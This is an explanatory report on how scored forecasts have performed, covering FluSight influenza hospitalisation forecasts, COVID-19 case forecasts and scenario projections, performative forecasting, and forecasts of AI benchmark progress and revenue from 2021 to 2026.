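When flu came back after the pandemic, ILI was no longer a good measure of it, because COVID-19 causes the same symptoms and people had changed when and whether they went to the doctor. Since the 2021–22 season, FluSight has asked teams to forecast weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed flu. Hospitals did not have to report this figure until February 2022, so the teams had very little history to fit, and their early forecasts suffered. The table's counts for the first two seasons come from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024), and those for the third come from the CDC.

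| Season | Outside models scored | Beat the baseline | Beat the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 21 | 5 | 1 |
| 2022–23 | 16 | 11 | 4 |
| 2023–24 | 28 | 19 | 1 |

Only one team, Delphi at Carnegie Mellon, beat the ensemble in both of the first two seasons. But the ensemble did very badly in some weeks, which the averages don't show. Admissions rose steeply in the autumn of 2022, to 26,600 in the peak week. In the worst week of that season, only 29% of state outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals one week ahead. Four weeks ahead, the lowest share was 15%. The following season was milder, but the ensemble's national 50% interval still missed both the rise in November and the fall in January.

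The hub depends on government figures, which have had gaps. Mandatory hospital reporting lapsed on 1 May 2024, so the CDC could not score forecasts for dates after that. Reporting resumed in November. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* that forecast submissions also stopped for the week of 25 January 2025, near the height of a severe flu season. They give no reason, but the new administration had ordered federal health agencies to pause public communications that week, which may explain the pause in submissions.

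The 2024–25 season had several peaks, and the ensemble did less well against its best rivals. Delphi's *season summary 2025* puts the ensemble's average WIS at 140.8, against 139.7 for Delphi's own model and 128.6 for the leader, PSI-PROF. Errors at the peak were about twice as large as before or after it. The good models, from Delphi and elsewhere, predicted the decline far too early. For COVID-19 admissions that winter, the ensemble beat every model, scoring 35.2 against 37.8 for the runner-up. Delphi also reran one of its flu models using the final, corrected data and found that its errors fell by about 20%, a sign of how much late reports still reduce accuracy.

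### Should better models count for more?

The simple median gives the best and worst models equal weight. For the 2017–18 flu season, Reich's group instead weighted 21 models by their performance in earlier seasons. According to *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S*, the combined forecast beat each of the 21 models on average and also beat the CDC's unweighted mean of all the entries.

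Those weights rested on years of forecasts from the same models. FluSight's line-up now changes every year, so Frutos and colleagues at the CDC tested weights that use only the last two, four or six weeks. If *r* is a model's recent WIS relative to the baseline, its weight is

$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta r_j}}$$

With θ at zero, all models get equal weight. With θ at 2, a model with a relative WIS of 0.7 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with 1.2. Each week they chose the θ that would have worked best in recent weeks, and capped any model's share of the total weight at 30%. The table shows errors for national forecasts, relative to the plain median.

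| Method | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weighted median, last 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Weighted mean, last 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Weighted mean, last 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Baseline | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.78 |

Some weighted method beat the plain median every year, but it was a different one each time, and the 2024–25 winner had more than twice the median's error two years earlier. Weighting helped more in state forecasts, where the best method improved on the median by 4% to 13%. Choosing the best method after the season is one of the errors Chatfield lists. Frutos and colleagues avoid it, and suggest keeping the plain median until one method wins consistently. Learning weights from a few weeks of data is also a form of overfitting, because models that did well during a steady rise may do badly at the peak.

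### Markets and machines

In January 2026 the betting site Polymarket began to offer weekly markets on US flu hospitalisations. A market can draw on anything its traders know, including news that no model uses. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compared 16 of these markets with FluSight. The market's odds ranked in the bottom quarter of FluSight's models, and the ensemble beat them on every score. When Dudley and Magdaleno mixed the two forecasts, the best mixture by two of their three scores gave the market no weight, and by the third, including the market brought a negligible gain. The market for the second week of the year put nearly 8% of its probability on totals lower than the number already reported, which was impossible because the total was cumulative.

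Weekly trading was only $15,000 to $25,000, so the result may not hold for a busier market. Dudley and Magdaleno think their method favoured the market because it included late prices. But they averaged prices over each market's whole life, so the average also included early prices, which were set with less information.

Artificial intelligence has been a stronger challenger. Influpaint, from the University of North Carolina, is a diffusion model, the type of system behind many image generators. It predicts the rest of a flu season roughly as an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture. It did slightly worse than the baseline in 2022–23. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that in 2023–24 it ranked 24th of 27 models on average WIS, and its 90% intervals held only 72% of outcomes. In 2024–25 it ranked first of 36. Its developers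 attribute the gain to improvements in the method and the training data. On relative WIS, which compares models on the forecasts they have in common, it came 11th that season. Average WIS is measured in patients, so large states and peak weeks dominate it, and Influpaint may have been especially good at forecasting those. Delphi's summary, which used a different comparison, names PSI-PROF as the winner for 2024–25.

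Google researchers had AI write the forecasting models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün et al., 2025) describes a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program while a search procedure scores each version and decides which ones to develop. The researchers used it to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States, and 14 of the resulting models scored better than the hub's ensemble.

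This is an impressive result, because no team's live entry had managed it for COVID-19 that winter. But Google's researchers ran their models on a season that was already over, whereas the ensemble's forecasts were public before the outcomes. A health official in December 2024 would not have known which of the many candidate models to choose. Influpaint faced the harder test of submitting forecasts in real time, and took three seasons to reach the top of one ranking.

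## COVID-19 case forecasts, 2020 to 2021: turning points and people's reactions

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts of reported cases in July 2020, three months after it began collecting forecasts of deaths. Case forecasts looked more useful because infections appear in case counts well before they can appear in death counts, so reliable case forecasts would have given hospitals and governments more time to prepare. The hub collected, combined and scored both kinds of forecast in much the same way. The death forecasts were reasonably accurate, but the CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts after about 17 months.

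### How the case forecasts scored

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases at the national, state and county levels. Teams submitted the forecasts between late July 2020 and December 2021, using 26 models. The table compares the results with those for deaths. The coverage figures come from an analysis by the hub's leaders, Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021).

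| | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Models that beat the baseline in state forecasts | 17 of 26 | 7 of 22 |
| Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% intervals, one week ahead | about 90% | about 90% |
| The same, four weeks ahead | 88% | under 80% |
| Ensemble's advantage over the baseline at longer range | grew | shrank |

Nationally, 11 of the case models beat the baseline. Nearly all were overconfident. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic scale, and the worst model's 95% intervals contained only 23%.

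The averages don't show when the forecasts failed. Lopez and colleagues sorted the weeks in each state into rising, peak, falling and trough phases, using estimates of how many others each case was infecting at the time, a number above 1 when an epidemic is growing. Most models scored worst in rising weeks and next worst in falling ones. As cases grew in the winter of 2020, and again in the Delta and Omicron waves of 2021, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals.

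Teams generally predicted too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling. They predicted a clear increase more often for peak weeks than for rising weeks, because they extended a rise that was about to stop. The baseline, which forecast no change, was wrong about the direction in every rising or falling week. It still beat most models in those weeks, but only because its prediction intervals were wider.

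Just after a peak in cases, CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2021) used data up to 9 January 2021 to give an ensemble forecast of 1.3 to 2.4 million new cases for the week ending 6 February. The ensemble predicted a stable or uncertain trend in every state, but cases fell steeply. According to Lopez and colleagues, only the one-week-ahead outcomes were inside the 95% intervals of forecasts made at that time.

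Even good forecasts would show some of this pattern. Sound 95% intervals miss some outcomes, and the misses cluster in weeks when something unusual happened. Lopez and colleagues assigned the phases afterwards, so selecting weeks of rapid growth partly selects for misses. But this selection can't explain why most models had low coverage over the whole period. Reich and colleagues also point out that the failures lasted several weeks at a time and recurred in separate waves, which chance alone would rarely produce.

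One model, LNQ-ens1, did better than the hub's ensemble, and its 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every scale. It combined three machine-learning models, and its developers reset the weights by hand each week. They stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its record does not cover two of the hardest periods.

### Why the CDC stopped publishing them

The hub's leaders first shortened the official ensemble's case forecasts, from four weeks ahead to two on 6 September 2021 and to one on 27 September. They settled on an informal rule that a forecast should be published only if its 95% intervals never contained fewer than half of outcomes for more than three weeks in a row. This is a reasonable minimum standard, but Reich and colleagues acknowledge that they chose it after looking at the results.

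Even the short-range forecasts then failed when Omicron arrived. The last set that the CDC posted, in December 2021, had the worst scores on record, and in most places the reported cases fell outside the 95% interval at every forecast range.

The CDC's explanation appears in *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022), a notice from its parent department, HHS, dated 26 January 2022. It cites "low reliability" because more reported case counts than expected had fallen outside the intervals of forecasts made one to four weeks ahead. The CDC would keep collecting case forecasts but would not summarise them until it saw sustained improvement. Lopez and colleagues date the decision to December 2021, while CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* (2023) gives February 2022. The earlier date is probably closer, given the January notice. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub kept producing a combined case forecast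 until 20 February 2023.

### Why cases were harder than deaths

Reported cases give forecasters advance notice of deaths. Suppose that 1% of people with a reported case die, on average three weeks after the report. If states report 200,000 cases this week, a forecaster can expect about 2,000 deaths three weeks from now without knowing what the epidemic will do next, because most of the people who will die are already ill.

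Official statistics contain no such early signal for cases. A case forecaster has to estimate infections that have not happened yet, and an error in the growth rate compounds. If 100,000 people test positive this week and she expects cases to grow 10% a week when the true rate is 40%, her forecast for next week is 30,000 too low (110,000 instead of 140,000). Her forecast for four weeks ahead is about 238,000 too low (146,000 instead of 384,000).

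Researchers looked for earlier signals in web searches, medical claims, online surveys and wastewater. Lopez and colleagues describe the gains from the first three as modest and the evidence on wastewater as mixed. Reich and colleagues found that digital signals helped most while case numbers were stable and often stopped helping when cases rose quickly.

Changes in testing and reporting were instrument changes that made the case count unstable. Laboratories gained capacity, people began testing at home, and states defined a case differently from one another and over time. Health departments also revised their figures or uploaded several days' cases at once. Lopez and colleagues found that their results hardly changed when they separately removed the weeks with revised counts, about 17% of the total, and the 3% of weeks with odd values. Neither check would catch a slow shift to home testing,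 so changes in testing may have done more harm than these checks suggest.

New variants changed the growth rate in ways that could not be predicted from past data. The Karlen-pypm model used data on which variants were circulating. Accounting for more contagious variants helped it predict the upswings fairly well, but it then often predicted far too many cases near the peak.

People and governments also responded to the epidemic. *SL-BiLEM* (2026), which proposes a model that includes this response, describes how rising cases make people more cautious and how their caution reduces later cases. When a government announces restrictions, a model fitted to earlier weeks relies on a relationship that no longer holds. The response can also fade. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) argues that people's willingness to cooperate depends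 on how dangerous the disease seems and how burdensome the precautions are, and that both change during an epidemic.

Only three of the 26 case models assumed that distancing or similar behaviour would change during the weeks they were forecasting. Only one of the three, CU-select, beat the baseline both nationally and in the states. Three models are too few to show whether allowing for changes in behaviour improved accuracy. Lopez and colleagues could not work out how much each cause contributed, because the teams described their methods only briefly and kept changing them.

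### When the forecast changes the outcome

So far the reaction has been to the epidemic, but people may also react to the forecast. Suppose that 1,000 cases would occur if nobody reacted, and that every 100 cases in the published forecast lead people to take precautions that cut the outcome by 4%. If *F* is the forecast and *y* the number of cases that then occur,

$$y = 1000\left(1 - 0.04 \times \frac{F}{100}\right) = 1000 - 0.4F$$

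Suppose there would be 1,000 cases if people ignored the forecast, but their reaction to a forecast of *F* cases reduces the number to 1000 − 0.4*F*. A forecast of 1,000 then leads to 600 cases, and a forecast of 600 leads to 760. The forecast is correct only when *F* = 1000 − 0.4*F*, so *F* = 1000 ÷ 1.4, or about 714.

Forecasts that influence what they predict are called performative. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) traces the study of them in machine learning to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. The field studies, among other things, what happens when forecasters keep updating on results that their own forecasts helped to produce. If the same situation kept recurring, a forecaster who started at 1,000 and then always published the last outcome would publish 600, 760, 696, 722 and 711. Her forecasts would approach 714 even though she knew nothing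 about how people react.

This works because people react mildly, with each extra forecast case preventing 0.4 actual cases. If every 100 forecast cases cut the outcome by 12%, each extra forecast case would prevent 1.2. A forecast of about 455 would still come true, but she would not reach it by updating. Starting from 500, she would publish 400, 520, 376 and 549, each further from 455 than the last.

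Sometimes no forecast can come true because people react to it. Suppose a government closes schools whenever the forecast is above 500 cases, and closing them cuts cases from 1,000 to 300. Any forecast above 500 then leads to 300 cases, and any forecast of 500 or less leads to 1,000. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a similar example and prove when the problem can be solved. The forecaster can instead publish two forecasts, 1,000 cases if schools stay open and 300 if they close. Both are correct whatever the government does, provided that the forecast affects cases only through the decision about schools and that nothing else affects both the decision and the cases.

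The second condition is hard to meet in a real epidemic, because the same alarming news that makes a government close schools also makes people stay at home. Another option Boeken and colleagues mention is to forecast only a short time ahead, before any reaction can have much effect. The hub gained this advantage when it limited its case forecasts to one week ahead, although its leaders made the change for accuracy.

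Scoring is also harder when forecasts affect decisions. Boeken and colleagues prove that scores that reward honesty in ordinary forecasting generally do not reward it in this setting, even for conditional forecasts. Suppose cases are easy to predict with schools closed and hard to predict with schools open. A forecaster will probably score better if schools close, so she has a reason to exaggerate her forecast of cases with schools open, which nobody can check once they close.

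A less accurate forecast can also lead to less illness. Only 600 people fall ill when the forecast is 1,000, compared with 714 when the forecast is 714 and exactly right. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, simulated an epidemic in which people reduce their contacts when the forecast peak is high. Reacting quickly to an accurate forecast lowered the peak by about 12%, compared with 8% for reacting to current infections. Forecasts that were too high lowered it further, and forecasts that were too low raised it. When people reacted slowly, the forecast made little difference.

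Record and Pershing ask whether forecasters should then exaggerate, and note that trust builds up over a series of forecasts. People who have seen several exaggerated warnings may ignore the next one. The percentages are weak evidence about COVID-19, because the researchers assumed that people would respond and chose numbers under which each case would infect ten others at the start, about four times as many as *Report 9* assumed.

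### Did published forecasts change behaviour?

There is decent evidence that governments used COVID-19 projections. Record and Pershing note that major national action in the United States and Britain came only after Imperial College released its projections of deaths. But the action also followed widespread signs of the epidemic, and either could have prompted it. The CDC says that case forecasts helped guide restrictions but gives no measure of the effect.

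Evidence about the public is weaker. Lopez and colleagues cite research by Padilla and colleagues on how charts of forecasts affected people's sense of risk, but people who feel at greater risk don't necessarily stay at home. In *When behavioural science can make a difference in times of COVID-19*, researchers tested four kinds of message, including plain information about the disease, and asked people the next day how well they had kept their distance. Some messages seemed to help, but the effects disappeared after correcting for the number of comparisons. After receiving the plain information, people who had only recently begun distancing reported keeping their distance better, while those who had been distancing for longer reported doing worse. None of the messages was a forecast, so this is only indirect evidence that forecasts may not have changed behaviour much.

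Projections could also have reassured people. Courthouse News reported that in spring 2021 the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, presented new scenarios and said the models gave "reasons to be quite hopeful for what the summer may bring". She also warned that variants could still raise cases. The Delta wave followed that summer. Nobody has shown that the hopeful message made people less careful, and low case numbers in early summer could have had that effect on their own.

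The direction of the errors is a better clue. A forecaster who ignores people's reaction to her warnings should predict too many cases, as in the example where a forecast of 1,000 cases leads to 600. But while cases were rising, the hub's teams mostly predicted too few, so reactions to the forecasts cannot explain the worst misses. Such reactions may have contributed to the overestimates after peaks, but reactions to the epidemic itself, growing immunity and the end of the holidays could explain those just as well. Measuring a forecast's effect would require comparing places or people that received it with similar ones that did not, which none of these works does.

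### Scenarios instead of forecasts

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, founded in December 2020, published conditional projections of the kind that Boeken and colleagues recommend. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) covers its 14 public rounds between February 2021 and November 2022. In a typical round, the organisers chose two uncertainties, such as how many people would get vaccinated and how contagious a new variant would be, and set a low and a high value for each, which made four scenarios. Four to nine teams then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for each scenario, 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

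The Scenario Modeling Hub combined models differently from the Forecast Hub. If one model's range is 80 to 120 cases and another's is 280 to 320, averaging the ends of the ranges gives 180 to 220, which is outside both. The Scenario Modeling Hub instead averaged the probabilities, which puts half on each range and keeps the disagreement visible. From the fourth round, it also dropped the most extreme values.

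Howerton and colleagues first checked whether reality fell between the low and high assumptions. It did for 14 of the 19 uncertainties they could check. They had no data to check the assumptions about distancing and similar measures, so this success rate doesn't show how well the modellers understood behaviour.

Unanticipated variants invalidated the assumptions in 7 of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. The organisers cancelled another round before release because Omicron had emerged. Each round took about five weeks from setting the scenarios to publishing the results, which used up part of the period in which the assumptions were likely to hold.

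To judge the models fairly, Howerton and colleagues removed the weeks after an unforeseen variant took over and kept the scenarios closest to what happened. This left 31% of the combinations of scenario and week. The four scenarios make different assumptions about the same weeks, so most of them have to be wrong, and the 31% is not a measure of how often the hub was right.

In the weeks and scenarios that remained, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 79% of case outcomes, against about 40% for a typical single model. Its case projections had 46% less error than a no-change baseline, but 48% more error than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which used newer data. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the closest scenarios afterwards favours the projections.

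Projections that stated their assumptions still had trouble with turning points. The ensemble correctly identified whether the numbers were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. It caught only 24% of the increases and projected a fall for another 23%.

The models also missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, even though both sets of scenarios had the variant's contagiousness about right. Howerton and colleagues suggest that protection from vaccines faded faster than expected and that people had become less cautious in early summer, when cases were low. The Omicron projections were much better, and for cases and hospital admissions they beat the four-week forecasts. By then the modellers had early data from South Africa, and people's behaviour was fairly stable.

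Scenarios can still guide a decision when the projected numbers are off, as long as the differences between scenarios are about right. In 2022 the hub projected the epidemic under different levels of uptake of an updated booster vaccine, and the results informed the recommendation that September to offer it to a wide range of age groups. Only the projection for the uptake that actually occurred can be checked against later data.

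## How forecasts of AI progress have scored, 2021 to 2026

Scored forecasts of AI progress are fewer and more recent than scored forecasts of disease. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to a proper scoring rule. Contestants gave probabilities for the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level.

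Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. Forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% on MATH, but the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the best system scored about 68%. Both scores were in the far tail of the forecasters' probability distributions. On the other two benchmarks, progress was somewhat faster than predicted for video recognition and somewhat slower for resistance to doctored images.

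The size of the MATH error depended on the deadline. The best score was about 7% until the day the forecasts fell due, when a new system's result of 50.3% came out. The forecast was 38 points too low, but if it had fallen due a day earlier, it would have been about 6 points too high.

Steinhardt also asked whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range they could give, which probably hurt the MMLU forecast. But he had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, whose members could draw any distribution. The score of 50.3%, reached in 2022, was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Forecasters had little to extrapolate from because few researchers had yet tried MATH. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at other new benchmarks instead. On one of them, LAMBADA, the best score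 had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that the MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and more information, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Steinhardt ranked himself level with the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and above the other groups, but noted that he had only two outcomes to go on.

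### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and related trends. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

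| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but they were too optimistic about the cost of clean hydrogen, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.

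Some of the superforecasters had probably missed recent news. Their first forecasts gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, although a system reached 50.3% at about the time they submitted them. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress.

### The 2025 survey

In late 2024 AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, analysed the answers of 421 forecasters. The last column of the table gives the median forecast's error divided by the error of a forecast of no change, so a figure below 1 means the median was more accurate.

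| Question | Latest value | Median forecast | Outcome | Error relative to no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.77 |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.43 |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.26 |
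| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.04 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.56 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 7.9 |

The median forecast beat the no-change forecast on all five benchmarks, though that is a weak test when scores are rising fast. The FrontierMath forecast was also less exact than it looks, because it combined errors in opposite directions that partly cancelled. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median answer was around 30% below the eventual outcome before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards.

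Forecasters did worse on revenue, partly because they had worse data. Developers publish benchmark scores with almost every new model, but they disclose revenue irregularly. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and the three companies' revenue at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains only a small part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8 times.

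Benchmark scores also cannot exceed 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast can look. The Cybench forecast missed by 20 points, which sounds better than missing revenue by half. But the forecasters expected the best system to fail 38% of the tasks and it failed 18%, so they were wrong about the failure rate by a factor of about two, much as they were about revenue. Benchmark forecasts therefore look more accurate than revenue forecasts partly because their errors are measured in percentage points.

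Real-world effects also depend on more people's decisions. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in four areas. Three ratings rose, and the median forecasts had put the chances of those increases at 60%, 65% and 30%. The 30% forecast was for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where forecasters had doubted that models could give much help to people with only basic training. Some also expected companies to avoid reporting dangerous abilities. The fourth question could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that area, persuasion, from its framework.

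### Whose median?

AI Digest recruited most respondents through posts on X and its newsletter. About 73% said they had worked on or studied AI, mostly for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

A large sample doesn't correct for a bias that respondents share. If newsletter readers tend to guess 10 points too high, the median of 421 readers will be about 10 points too high, and so will the median of 42,000. Benchmark progress in 2025 happened to be about as fast as this group expected, but a slower year would have made the same people look biased. Their views on AI did not shape every answer, though. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as the rest, and the group underestimated revenue despite being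 unusually confident about AI.

Choosing forecasters with good records does not settle what to expect from AI either, because they can disagree. Sempere notes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* that his group, Samotsvety, expected much more from AI than the superforecasters FRI had chosen. Both groups had done well on short-term questions.

Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and roughly a third did. On the benchmark questions, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the outcome, which is close to the intended 80%. On revenue, only 58% did. These percentages describe many people's answers to the same few questions, so they are little evidence of whether any one forecaster's intervals would contain the outcome about 80% of the time over many questions.

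### The forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. One was for the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, where she now works. A system's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. The best system then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She thought recent progress might be faster than that and forecast 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40.

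In February METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. On 5 March Cotra wrote that her forecast was much too low and that she now expected more than 100 hours. No measured system had passed 24 hours, and the 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model had already solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and going from 12 to 24 hours would take only one doubling in ten months, compared with about three for her new forecast.

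Both forecasts may be hard to score, because METR was running out of tasks that the best systems could not do. In November, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described capabilities as also getting harder to measure.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answer new questions roughly once a month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from 20 April to 11 May about METR's stricter measure, the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at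 3.1 hours.

In August, Cotra scored ten more of her forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence. For each of five kinds of task, she had named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance.

| Task | Easier version (80%) | Harder version (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing video games | Done | Not yet |
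| Planning events | Unclear | Not yet |
| Making films | Nearly | Not yet |
| Designing games | Probably done | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Done | Ambiguous |

A well-calibrated forecaster should see about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones done by December. The August results are consistent with that. Cotra thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but ten tasks, several with unclear results, can't establish this. She also judged the results herself, with help from two AI models that sometimes disagreed.

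The yearly State of AI Report, written by an investor, grades its own predictions too. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate is impossible to interpret without probabilities, because getting half right is good for bold predictions but poor for safe ones. *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario, raises the same problem. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* marks each of its predictions from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The difficulty mark serves as a baseline, but it rests on the grader's opinion, formed after the event.

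AI Digest is running its survey again, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* asks for forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. The outcomes will not be known until the end of 2026.

### Compared with the disease hubs

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare forecasting human-level AI to early pandemic modelling, which also had high stakes and few events to learn from. The table compares the forecasts in this section with the COVID-19 Forecast Hub.

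| | COVID-19 Forecast Hub | AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved questions | Weekly deaths in every state for 79 weeks, at four ranges | 38 in FRI's tournament after three years, only some on AI; ten in the 2025 survey |
| Frequency | Weekly, same questions | Mostly yearly; FRI's panel is monthly but rarely repeats a question |
| Baseline | Published by the hub each week | Added afterwards, or missing |
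| Archive | All forecasts in one public format | Surveys and platforms keep theirs; others are scattered across blog posts |
| Independence | Many separate teams | Few models, and many forecasters who read the same sources |
| Settling outcomes | One named source of counts | Rules sometimes unclear or changed |

Independence matters because combining forecasts helps only when their errors differ. Sarma and colleagues note that single teams or individuals produced most of the influential models of when human-level AI will arrive, and that no one has systematically tried to reproduce them. Some forecasters also have inside information. A participant in Steinhardt's contest commented that he had known GPT-4's MMLU score months before it was public and had skipped that question. Another reader thought he should have used what he knew, since the aim was an accurate forecast. Some benchmarks also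 have ties to AI companies. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score.

The hub also had a fairly stable measure, because deaths meant much the same thing from week to week even when states revised the counts. AI questions often lack such a measure. Soon after the June 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH. Steinhardt's readers disagreed about whether such results should count, because an older question had a rule against calculators and his apparently did not. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, in the middle of the forecast period, so the scores of 24.5% at the start and 72.6% at the end are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI at first recorded the final score as 66.3%.

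The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried to avoid disputes over the meaning of "artificial general intelligence" by asking when more than half of its panel will agree that it exists. This guarantees an answer, but the answer will be a matter of opinion. The method has also caused confusion. Readers of FRI's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which presented the panel, objected that FRI had reported probabilities for several scenarios without ever asking the panel for them, and FRI changed the report's wording.

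### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Suppose that Ann is a better forecaster than Bob, and that her forecast is closer to the outcome on 60% of questions. On ten independent questions, she wins more often than he does with a probability of 63%. They tie 20% of the time, and Bob comes out ahead 17% of the time. For Ann to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the number of questions *n* must satisfy

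$$\frac{(0.6-0.5)\,n}{\sqrt{0.6\times 0.4\times n}} = 1.645$$

which gives about 65. At ten questions a year, that takes six and a half years. Weekly forecasts for 50 states would supply 65 questions in two weeks.

Neither set of questions is really independent. A wave of infection hits many states together, and one strong new model can raise the scores on every benchmark. If each pair of questions in a round has a correlation of ρ in who wins, then *m* questions carry only as much information as

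$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

| Correlation ρ | Ten questions a year are worth | Time to reach 65 | 50 states a week are worth | Time to reach 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.5 years | 50 | 2 weeks |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 18 years | 4.6 | 14 weeks |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 36 years | 2.0 | 33 weeks |

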